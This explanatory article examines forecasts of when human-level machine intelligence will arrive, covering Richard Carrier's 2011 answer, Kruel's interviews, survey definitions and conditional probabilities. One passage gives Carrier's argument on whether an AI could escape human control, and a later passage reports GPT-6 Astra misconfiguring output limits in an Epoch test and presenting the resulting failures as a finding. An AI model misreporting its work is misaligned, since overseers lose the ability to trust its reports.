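# Expert estimates of when human-level machine intelligence will arrive, and how historians and philosophers have reasoned about the date

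## A historian's answer in 2011 and how to read it

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means a machine that matches humans across a wide range of mental work. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked people to estimate when it will arrive. Most respondents work in computer science, but philosophers, historians, practised forecasters and members of the public have also answered. Researchers usually ask them to assume that no catastrophe stops scientific progress. Respondents usually give a year, or several years with a probability for each.

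Informed people disagree widely about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI), starts from a 2009 conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's researchers, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky expected a machine able to improve itself within one to ten decades. Aaronson saw no reason in principle why such machines couldn't exist, but thought "a few thousand years" was a more reasonable estimate. The date affects whether people need to work on the consequences now or can leave them to remote descendants. How much to believe a given date depends on details that people tend to leave out when they repeat it. One short answer from a historian includes most of these details.

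### Three years and three probabilities

Late in 2011 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed a set of questions to Richard Carrier. Carrier has a doctorate in ancient history from Columbia University and specialises in the intellectual history of Greece and Rome, including its science and technology. He also defends Bayesian reasoning, which means holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a mathematical rule as evidence comes in. Kruel asked him for the years by which he would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to "the development of roughly human-level machine intelligence", assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Carrier's whole reply was 2020/2040/2080.

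This is a 10/50/90 answer. Each year in it carries the probability that HLMI arrives *by* then, so the percentages accumulate. If T stands for the year of arrival, Carrier committed himself to

P(T ≤ 2020) = 0.10, P(T ≤ 2040) = 0.50, P(T ≤ 2080) = 0.90.

By subtraction, the three estimates give a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2020, 40% from 2021 through 2040, 40% from 2041 through 2080, and 10% later or never. The average is two percentage points a year from 2021 through 2040 and one point a year from 2041 through 2080. The estimates don't determine how the probability is distributed within each period, so anyone who draws a smooth curve through the three points has to assume its shape.

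Carrier's median estimate for HLMI is 2040, meaning that he put half of his probability on either side of that year. Shortening this to "Carrier expects HLMI in 2040" loses most of his answer. He thought HLMI was as likely to arrive between 2041 and 2080 as between 2021 and 2040. Its absence at the end of 2020 was only a weak test of his estimates, because he had given a 90% chance that it would not have arrived by then. Surveys of this kind report medians rather than means because calculating a mean would require knowing which years Carrier had in mind for his last 10%, and if any of that 10% stands for "never", there is no finite mean.

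Then there is the assumption. Kruel attached a remark to the question that put it into symbols: P(human-level AI by a given year | no wars ∧ no disasters ∧ beneficial political and economic development). The vertical bar reads "given", the wedge reads "and", and the whole expression is a conditional probability. In general,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

which amounts to throwing away every future in which B fails and asking in what share of the remainder A comes true. Carrier's 50% by 2040 therefore applies only to futures that go well in the ways Kruel listed. It is not the plain chance of HLMI by 2040, and to get from one to the other a reader would need further estimates, beginning with how likely those fortunate futures are, that Kruel did not ask for. The remark also demands more than the question above it. A century can contain plenty of wars without any global catastrophe, and Carrier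 did not indicate which version he had in mind.

### The reasons Carrier gave

Carrier did not explain how he arrived at the three years. He argued at some length in reply to other interview questions, mainly about whether an AI could escape human control and how fast a human-level machine could make itself superhuman.

Carrier argued that humans could keep control of an AI because it would depend on a power grid, on servers that people can smash and on an internet that people can switch off by hand. To become independent, it would need its own robots, power supplies and factories, and he thought these would take so long to build that humans would notice and stop it.

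He argued that the speed of progress beyond human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would depend on testing and debugging. A human-level machine built "tomorrow" would have to wait for someone to manufacture new circuits, supply them with power and find the faults in each redesign. If somebody funded that work, he gave the machine at least a 33% chance of reaching massively superhuman intelligence within five years, at least 67% within ten, and at least 90% within 25. If HLMI first came fifty years later, when all the work could happen cheaply in a single room, he put the chance of reaching that level within days at 90% or more.

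Kruel had mentioned a fast internet connection in the question, and Carrier replied that this confused intelligence with knowledge. A machine that thinks ten times as fast as a person can learn ten times as fast, up to the limit of the data it can access. When it finishes reading, it knows what a good team of human designers already knows, but it is no cleverer than they are. To become cleverer, it must redesign itself, which requires another round of testing and debugging.

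These arguments concern what happens after HLMI exists, so someone could accept all of them and expect it to arrive in 2025 or 2200. At most, they suggest that hardware and engineering determine the pace of progress, which is consistent with a wide range of dates.

Carrier came closest to giving a reason for the date when Kruel asked whether any milestone would convince him that HLMI was within five years. He doubted that there would be one. He wrote that HLMI would come "gradually and unexpectedly" and that people would argue over when, or whether, it had happened. If so, any single arrival date, including his own, is partly a matter of convention. But he said that once machines reached the level of a well-trained dog, he would give human-level AI a 10% chance within five years, 25% within ten, 50% within twenty and 90% within forty.

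The ladder allows a rough check of Carrier's dates. With a typical lag of twenty years, a median of 2040 implies dog-level AI at around 2020, which was at least a coherent belief in 2011. His 10% for 2020 is harder to reconcile with the ladder. To get a 10% chance of HLMI by the end of 2020 from these figures, he would have had to be sure of dog-level AI by the end of 2015, or think it about 40% likely to arrive almost immediately. He gave no sign of expecting either. A wholly unexpected breakthrough could have skipped the ladder, but he called such discoveries very improbable. Most likely he produced the two sets of numbers separately and never compared them, as people commonly do when they answer a long questionnaire by e-mail.

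Another interviewee, Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, answered the same wording with 2017/2027/2062 and gave a brief derivation. He put most of his probability between 2020 and 2030 because he expected hardware able to simulate a brain to become widely available, with software five to ten years behind. He also admitted that he had doubled and halved his figures within the past few minutes. Still, a reader can check his premises about hardware, whereas Carrier gave no premises to check for 2040.

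Carrier's answer about human extinction suggests how he handled numbers. He distinguished AI that proves more powerful than its makers expected from AI so much more powerful that they cannot take the power back. He put the chance that the first kind would wipe out humanity, without people choosing to be replaced, below 10⁻²⁰, and gave the same limit for the chance that the second kind would ever exist. If that confidence were justified, someone who made one such claim every second since the Big Bang should expect never to have been wrong. Commenters under the interview called the figures wildly overconfident. One suspected a trick of definition, because Carrier had described the first kind as a sort of accident over which humans "will prevail", which made extinction next to impossible. That may excuse the first figure, but the second is a flat prediction that a certain kind of machine will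 never exist, and the argument from infrastructure supports "unlikely" at best.

The overconfidence may not apply to the dates, because Kruel chose the percentages there and Carrier only had to supply years. Still, it is a reason to treat the years as approximate. Another is that all three end in zero, as do the years Carrier gave (2500/3000/4000) for humanity's voluntary passage into a successor species he called *Homo cyberneticus*.

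### Kruel's other interviews

Carrier was one of several dozen people Kruel approached to gauge how academics saw the risks of AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the project to 2011–2013. In a standard e-mail, Kruel addressed each person as "a noted expert", explained that he was not a journalist and held no formal academic post, and listed the people who had already replied. *Interview series on risks from AI*, a wiki page for the project, lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers, among others.

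AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about the future of AI, counts 37 interviewees in its summary, *Kruel AI Interviews*. Twenty of them gave full numerical answers to the question about dates. The median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%.

"Median" has two meanings here. Carrier's 2040 is the year that divides one man's probability in half. The 2035 is the median of twenty people's medians, calculated as the midpoint between the tenth and eleventh of their 50% years, ordered from earliest to latest. The 10% and 90% years are each calculated separately in the same way, so possibly nobody in the series held the view 2025/2035/2070. It is an aggregate forecast, a single distribution or date computed from many people's answers, and about the simplest kind there is.

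A group median does not depend on how far out an extreme answer lies. Had Carrier written 4000 instead of 2040, the median would still have been 2035. MIRI left him out. By its count, Kruel had interviewed 34 people by May 2013, and all but Carrier, a historian, could pass as experts of one kind or another in AI or computer science. Nineteen of those 33 had given full answers, and their medians were again 2025, 2035 and 2070. If Carrier was the twentieth, as seems likely, including him changed none of the three medians. His own answer starts five years earlier than the medians and ends ten years later, so it reflects somewhat more uncertainty about the date than the composite does.

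To support combining answers, MIRI quotes the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who found that an average forecast is often more accurate than the vast majority of the individual forecasts in it. Averaging partly cancels errors when some people guess too early and others too late, but it does not remove an error that everyone shares. MIRI raised this worry about Kruel's interviews and three similar surveys, whose participants were disproportionately enthusiasts for human-level AI. AI Impacts sorted 27 of Kruel's interviewees whose predictions were detailed enough to use, and classed ten as researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI, a later common name for roughly human-level AI), thirteen as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. Even Carrier was less of an outsider than his profession suggests. He told Kruel at the start that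 he followed and supported the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and that his answers would therefore not be too surprising.

Some readers still held Carrier's profession against him. In *Richard Carrier on the Singularity*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected to his claim about the limits of Moore's Law, the long-running growth in computing power. The commenter remarked that Carrier was "a historian, not a physicist" and proposed discounting all his predictions, but admitted that the counterexamples offered against him, which drew on speculative physics, were far-fetched.

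The medians exclude 17 of the 37 people because they did not give a full set of numbers. Some people decline because they find the exercise meaningless. The AI researcher Pei Wang, for example, told Kruel that it made little sense to talk of "probability" in the question about extinction. If people who decline to give years also tend to expect a longer wait, the medians are too early, and we could not tell this from the other twenty answers.

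Kruel also did not ask everyone the same question. He asked Carrier about "roughly human-level machine intelligence". In the later version he asked about AI that roughly equals or beats people, "perhaps unevenly", in programming, engineering, mathematics and science, and he moved the condition of beneficial political and economic development from the explanatory remark into the question itself. On the discussion page of *Interview series on risks from AI*, he defended the care he had taken by saying that he had twice asked LessWrong's readers to help refine the questions and had changed them both times. The changes presumably improved the questions, but a respondent might reasonably give the later version an earlier date, because a machine could do excellent mathematics and engineering and still fail at much other mental work. AI Impacts writes that Kruel asked "something similar to" the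 later wording, whereas MIRI printed that wording as though all nineteen experts had answered it. The medians mix replies to different questions, and neither summary gives the proportions.

### What to ask of any such date

Carrier's answer and Kruel's medians leave a reader with the same questions, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. What did the milestone include? "Human-level" can cover everything people do with their minds or four technical fields.
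2. What did the respondent have to assume about wars, disasters and politics, and how likely is that assumption to hold?
3. Who answered, who chose them, and does their knowledge bear on the date?
4. Did the questioner supply probabilities and ask for years, or supply years and ask for probabilities? If many people answered, how did someone turn their replies into one date?
5. If the date comes from the growth of computing power and an estimate of what the brain does, do the figures hold up?
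6. If it comes from a pattern in history, is the pattern real, and does HLMI belong to it?
7. Does the answer leave room for the view that HLMI will never come, or that nobody can date it?
8. What did other people say when they faced a similar question, before and since?
9. How does the answer look now that some of its years have passed?

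## Defining human-level machine intelligence

Kruel changed his definition partway through his interviews, and nobody can now tell how much this affected the answers. Other questioners' definitions differ in how much work the machine must do, how well it must do it, whether it must do physical work, and how much it may cost.

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) collected answers from 35 people at an Oxford conference that January. The survey form defined HLMI as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Kruel asked Carrier nearly the same question later that year but left out the definition, so Carrier had to rely on his own idea of "human-level".

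For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and thought it would put some respondents off. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which has the same initials, and meant a machine able to work in most professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. The complaint was fair, because the standard for a job like surgery depends on whether the machine is compared with a typical surgeon or a typical person, who can't operate. Müller and Bostrom also came to think that they should have explained "most". If one of ten occupations employed 60% of all workers, a machine that could do only the other nine could work in most professions but couldn't do most people's jobs.

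The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which polled authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022 and 2023, kept the name "high-level machine intelligence" but raised the standard. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues defined it as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

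*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the newest of these definitions. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate forecasts). The machine must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (better than about nine in ten colleagues) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

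| Definition | Range of work | Standard | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Can substitute for humans | No | No limit |
| Müller and Bostrom | Most professions | A typical human | Not stated | No limit |
| Kruel's later interviews | Programming, engineering, mathematics, science | Roughly equal or better, perhaps unevenly | Not stated | No limit |
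| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes | Below human workers |
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | No | Up to five times human labor |

One definition is harder than another if any machine that met the first would also meet the second. The harder milestone can't then arrive first, so for any year t

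P(T_harder ≤ t) ≤ P(T_easier ≤ t),

and a consistent respondent gives the harder one the same median year or a later one.

By this rule ESPAI's definition is harder than the Oxford one, and the Oxford one is harder than Kruel's, since his four fields are only part of what people do with their minds. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "every". If machines master tasks one by one at times T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, they master most tasks by around the middle time but every task only by the latest. A single difficult task can therefore delay ESPAI's milestone by decades without delaying Müller and Bostrom's.

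The rule doesn't rank every pair of definitions. Müller and Bostrom set a low standard, but many professions involve lifting, repairing or nursing, so their machine probably needs a capable body. The LEAP machine needs no body but has to beat very good lawyers and accountants. A forecaster would therefore date LEAP's milestone earlier if they expect robotics to lag, and later if they expect machines to stall at mediocre office work.

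### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI offers better evidence of how much the wording matters than a comparison of dates across these surveys, because the surveys also differ in their respondents and years. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers about high-level machine intelligence and another about full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions came with the same instructions about juries and feasibility.

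Respondents in all three surveys put FAOL much later than HLMI, although it should arrive no later. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

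The gap appears at the early end of the curves as well as the far end. In 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, four and fourteen years after the survey. The 50% years were 24 and 93 years away. At both points the FAOL group expected a wait between three and four times as long.

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question carried the no-disruption condition, an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Perhaps the FAOL group allowed for wars and disasters. A rough calculation shows how much they would have had to allow. Suppose the two milestones are the same event, with a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 if nothing disrupts science. A straight line between the FAOL group's 10% and 50% years gives about 15% by 2047. Since

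P(FAOL by 2047) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(FAOL by 2047 | no disruption),

the chance of no disruption could be at most 0.15/0.50, or 30%. Respondents would have to think a major disruption of science before mid-century more than twice as likely as not. A more generous reading of the curve, 20% by 2047, still implies a 60% chance of disruption. Some researchers may be that gloomy, but it seems unlikely that the average respondent was, and many probably never noticed that a condition was missing.

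The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for all jobs. People who answered the HLMI question had been thinking about particular tasks, such as folding laundry, and respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks in the survey at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. A future survey could test this explanation by asking half the FAOL group the final question without the earlier ones.

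Respondents may also have understood "task" as something short and well specified, and "occupation" as including the vague responsibilities that come with a job. Their answers about single jobs fit this reading. They expected AI researchers to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks, and later than HLMI itself, although machines capable of "every task" could surely do AI research. The difficulty of physical work can't explain that answer, because AI researchers mostly work at computers, while the 39 tasks included wiring a house and running a race on two legs.

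Two more explanations probably contribute less. Respondents may have taken "full automation of labor" to mean that machines have actually taken the jobs, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. If so, they were predicting some seventy years in which employers keep paying people for work that machines do better and for less. The 2116 date also depends partly on the shape of the curve that Grace and colleagues fitted, because half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually no more than fifty years ahead. That makes the exact year doubtful but can't explain the ten-year gap at 10%.

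Another result suggests that the FAOL figure is the outlier. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting those rates forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Still, neither the HLMI nor the FAOL figure alone represents what AI researchers think, so a report that they expect human-level AI by 2047 should add that a random sample of the same people, asked about occupations, said 2116.

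### The claim that it has already arrived

Some academics think that human-level machine intelligence has already arrived. In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They used a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and concluded that current large language models meet it. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* had already made a similar claim, comparing the frontier models of its day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its faults.

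Chen and his co-authors argued that people ask more of machines than of each other. According to Erika Johnson, writing for their university, they first ruled out perfection, mastery of every field, human-like thinking and superhuman abilities as requirements for general intelligence. They then sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. A study at the same university had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second tier includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which hardly any human achieves. In their view, the models had passed the first two tiers, and no one expects more than that of a person.

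The philosophy blog Daily Nous summarised the comment in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and readers underneath quoted and disputed its answers to several objections. Chen and his co-authors answered the objection that the models have no goals of their own by saying that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Will Conner thought this far too quick, because on one plausible view a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations. They answered the objection that the models have no bodies by saying that people would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. Daniel Story replied that this changes the subject, because the alien might be intelligent but wouldn't meet the definition they began with if it couldn't do the human tasks that involve movement. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes the related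 complaint that Chen and his co-authors move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though the two were the same.

Other respondents reject inferring intelligence from behavior. Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, imagined a look-up table large enough to hold a good answer to every possible input. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He argued that when a person gives good answers, our knowledge that a human brain produced them is also proper evidence, not bias. In *AI and the human mind*, published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that the known mechanism by which the models generate text explains what they do, with no need to infer understanding. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cited a comparison in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The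 two often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin, people held back while the models stayed confident.

Most of this second dispute doesn't affect how to read the surveys, because all five survey definitions concern what a machine can do. If Maudlin's look-up table could do every job better and more cheaply than people, it would satisfy ESPAI's definition whether or not it was intelligent. His argument does matter for interpreting test results. People who can do one hard thing can usually do many ordinary ones, so an olympiad medal is good evidence of a young person's other abilities. Machines' abilities aren't linked in the same way, so passing an exam is weaker evidence that a machine can do the job.

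Quattrociocchi and colleagues also made this point, and argued that Chen and his co-authors had redefined AGI by relying so heavily on tests. They attributed AI's solutions to open mathematical problems to quick recombination of known techniques. That part of their reply is now dated, because AI systems have since proved much harder theorems.

Chen compares the machine with an individual. He says a machine need not be able to do every cognitive task, since no single person can. Grace and colleagues, like the designers of LEAP, compare it with the whole workforce, where a specialist does each job. A machine could be more versatile than any human and still be worse than the specialist at each job. Chen and his co-authors may therefore be right about the question they chose, but that would not settle whether Carrier's milestone, or anyone else's, has been reached.

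### Applying the definitions to the systems of late 2026

The claim spread beyond universities in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither specified a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

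The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models in October by the standards Epoch applies to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In one experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None of them met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's own capabilities index.

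That last result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. If testers drop each task once a model masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The results show that models still can't do important parts of the job, but not how much of the job those parts make up.

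Kruel's later definition is the closest to being met. AI systems now solve mathematical problems that specialists could not solve for decades, and the definition allows for weaker results elsewhere with the phrase "perhaps unevenly". Lee found this unevenness in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, where Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software. Results in science are less clear, since Hong and colleagues found models good at suggesting research directions but poor at turning them into workable experiments. Whether Kruel's definition has already been met therefore depends on how strictly one judges AI's work in science.

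The Oxford definition is harder to satisfy, because the AI has to be good enough for an employer to replace the human with it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) used a similar but easier standard, which requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" met this standard, so an AI that can do "virtually all cognitive tasks" must be further off.

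Mollick also notes that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. This counts against Müller and Bostrom's milestone having been reached, even though the milestone requires AI to perform only as well as a typical worker. AI may be close to that standard for the desk work within those jobs. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study, necessarily of older models, which found that AI's work was mostly minimally sufficient. The models did better at the written tasks in construction and maintenance jobs than at legal and IT work, but those tasks are far from the whole of a builder's job.

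ESPAI's two milestones have not been reached. A single task that people still do better rules out "every task", and Epoch found several. The LEAP definition allows failure on up to a tenth of the tasks in an occupation, but it covers every mainly non-physical occupation and compares the machine with the best tenth of professionals. Models that can't yet satisfy an ordinary research employer are unlikely to meet that standard. The cost clause may matter less. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, but they don't estimate what a human would charge for the same work, which LEAP's limit depends on.

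### Testing a definition before using it

Anyone asking for a date should first settle who will decide that the milestone has arrived. Of the five definitions, only LEAP's does this, by counting AGI as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. This gives the forecast a definite outcome, but it also means that panelists are partly predicting each other's opinions. The other four leave the decision to the reader, so people could end up arguing over whether HLMI had happened, as Carrier predicted.

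The judge then needs to know what evidence counts. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. In this test, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself. Anyone who had promised to recognise AGI at a score of 90% would have needed to specify the set-up in advance.

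A definition of human-level machine intelligence needs a cost limit, or at least a comparison with the cost of human workers. Without one, a machine that used a power station's output to replace a single clerk would count as human-level. ESPAI requires the machine to be cheaper than people, while LEAP allows it to cost up to five times as much. This difference could separate their dates by several years even if the definitions otherwise matched.

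A definition of human-level machine intelligence should state whether it includes physical work, because respondents will otherwise make different assumptions. LEAP's designers excluded physical work, but they described the rest of their milestone in two ways. In a footnote to the same post, they summarised AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Their full definition requires only 90th-percentile performance, but in every mainly non-physical occupation. The full definition is the one to quote with LEAP's dates.

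## Stating the condition: assuming no catastrophe

Respondents who know exactly which machine a surveyor means must still decide which futures to consider. Most surveyors tell them to assume no disruption. Surveyors have worded this condition in three main ways since 2011.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked for years "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", and Kruel used the same words in his question to Carrier. Kruel's explanatory remark added a stronger condition of no wars, no disasters, and beneficial political and economic development. Müller and Bostrom told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues used that wording for ESPAI's HLMI question. Müller and Bostrom wanted answers comparable with earlier ones, and they called the Oxford question "quite similar" to theirs. But the three wordings differ on whether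 to rule out events that could easily happen.

| Event | No global catastrophe halts progress | No wars, no disasters, beneficial development | No major negative disruption of science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Allow for it | Set it aside | Allow for it, unless very deep |
| Regional war | Allow for it | Set it aside | Depends on where |
| Chip embargo | Allow for it | Probably set it aside | Unclear |
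| Agreed pause on AI | Allow for it | Depends on whether it is beneficial | Unclear |

Under the Oxford wording, respondents should ignore an event only if it is a global catastrophe that halts progress. None of the four events meets both conditions. The pause comes closest, because its purpose is to halt progress, but a treaty isn't a catastrophe. A careful respondent would therefore give later years to allow for the chance of such a treaty.

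Taken literally, the "no wars" in Kruel's remark was already false when he wrote it, because American troops were fighting in Afghanistan in late 2011. A conditional probability is undefined if its condition is impossible, because the formula then divides by zero. Carrier presumably took the remark to mean "no wars big enough to matter", but each respondent has to decide how big that is.

Müller and Bostrom's condition, that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, is the hardest to apply. A war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, would disrupt AI research far more than a bloodier war elsewhere. An embargo can slow laboratories in one country without affecting the rest. A pause stops one line of research while other sciences continue, and its supporters wouldn't call it negative. Covid-19 closed laboratories around the world in 2020,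 which sounds like a major negative disruption, yet AI research kept advancing quickly.

### Defeaters and the completion conjecture

Philosophers who argue that such machines will come need a similar condition, and they have defined theirs more carefully. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, "absent defeaters". He defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He assumed that someone will do what they are able to do if they want to enough and their circumstances are reasonably good, so a defeater must affect either circumstances or motives. Situational defeaters include nuclear war and energy shortages, while motivational ones include losing interest in AI or deciding to prevent others from building it.

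On this definition, an agreed pause counts as a defeater. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not block the technology, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

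The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, took the clause to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading the argument would be empty, since it would predict only that the machines will come unless something stops them. Chalmers's definition is narrower. If HLMI never arrives because nobody can find the right algorithms, then people never had the capacity to build it, and Chalmers is wrong because no defeater was involved. He admits that the line blurs for resources, because a lack of energy might keep people from using a capacity or might mean that they never had it. Survey respondents face the same difficulty. If training HLMI turns out to need more electricity than anyone can supply, the technology is too hard and has not been disrupted, so the years respondents give should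 allow for that possibility.

The condition leaves open whether the machines will come. Another philosopher, Jesse Prinz, suggested that people might first destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not" in *The Singularity: A Reply*, and added that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion. He had pointed out in the original paper that nothing in the study of AI can rule out a nuclear war, so people have to judge its likelihood on other grounds. This is also a good reason for surveyors to add the condition, since AI researchers have no special knowledge of nuclear war. Without the condition, two researchers who agreed about the technology could give very different years because one was more pessimistic about politics.

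Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote both the 2011 survey and the 2012–2013 one, has proposed a principle that assumes much less, which he called the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009). It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. He reasons that neglect only delays a technology, because as instruments and general understanding improve, it becomes so easy to develop that even a tiny effort is enough.

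If HLMI is possible and the conjecture is true, a recession, an embargo or a temporary pause can delay HLMI but can't prevent it. Even a collapse that lasted three centuries would only postpone it, if science later recovered. The conjecture covers far more futures than the survey conditions do, but it gives no date and would still be true if HLMI took ten thousand years.

Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, for example if they permanently banned AI while continuing the rest of science. These possibilities help interpret the answer "never", which both surveys allowed. Someone who expects a nuclear war to end civilisation shouldn't give that answer, because the condition rules out such a war. Yet 28 of Müller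 and Bostrom's 170 responses had "never" for the 90% year. Some of these people may have doubted that HLMI was achievable or that anyone would choose to build it, and others may have overlooked the instruction.

### Converting an answer to a plain chance

To convert a conditional answer into the plain chance of HLMI, let C mean that no disruption ends progress by year t. Then

P(by t) = P(by t | C) × P(C) + P(by t | not C) × P(not C).

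The respondent supplies only P(by t | C), the probability that human-level machine intelligence arrives by year t if there is no catastrophe. To get the overall probability, a reader has to estimate P(C) and P(by t | not C). The latter can be above zero even if a ruined civilisation builds no advanced machines, because people could build one in 2050, before a disaster in 2070.

Carrier's 2020/2040/2080 can illustrate the conversion, with an invented risk. Suppose that each year after 2011 brings a 0.5% chance of a disruption that ends progress permanently, whatever the state of AI. The chance of getting through n years is then 0.995ⁿ. If Carrier spread his 10%, 40% and 40% evenly over the periods ending in 2020, 2040 and 2080, the midpoints of these periods fall about 4.5, 19 and 49 years after the end of 2011. HLMI arrives only if progress lasts that long, which gives approximately:

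- By 2020: 0.10 × 0.995^4.5 = 0.10
- By 2040: 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.995^19 = 0.46
- By 2080: 0.46 + 0.40 × 0.995^49 = 0.77

Carrier's 10/50/90 therefore becomes roughly 10/46/77 for the same years. The formula also gives about 77% for 2080. The chance of no disruption by then is 0.995^69, or 71%, so the first term is 0.90 × 0.71 = 0.64. The remaining 0.13 or so comes from futures in which HLMI arrives before the disruption. Leaving those futures out would cut Carrier's 90% too far, to 64%.

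| Yearly chance of a progress-ending disruption | HLMI by 2020 | HLMI by 2040 | HLMI by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Carrier's answer) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 49% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| 1% | 10% | 43% | 67% |
| 2% | 9% | 36% | 51% |

The risk of catastrophe accumulates, so it affects late dates much more than early ones. At 0.5% a year, Carrier's median moves from 2040 to about 2045, but the probability never reaches 90%. It is 77% by 2080, and even if all of his remaining 10% came immediately afterwards, it would add only seven points. If a survey left out the no-catastrophe condition, someone who shared his view of the technology and accepted this estimate of the risk would have to answer "never" when asked for the 90% year.

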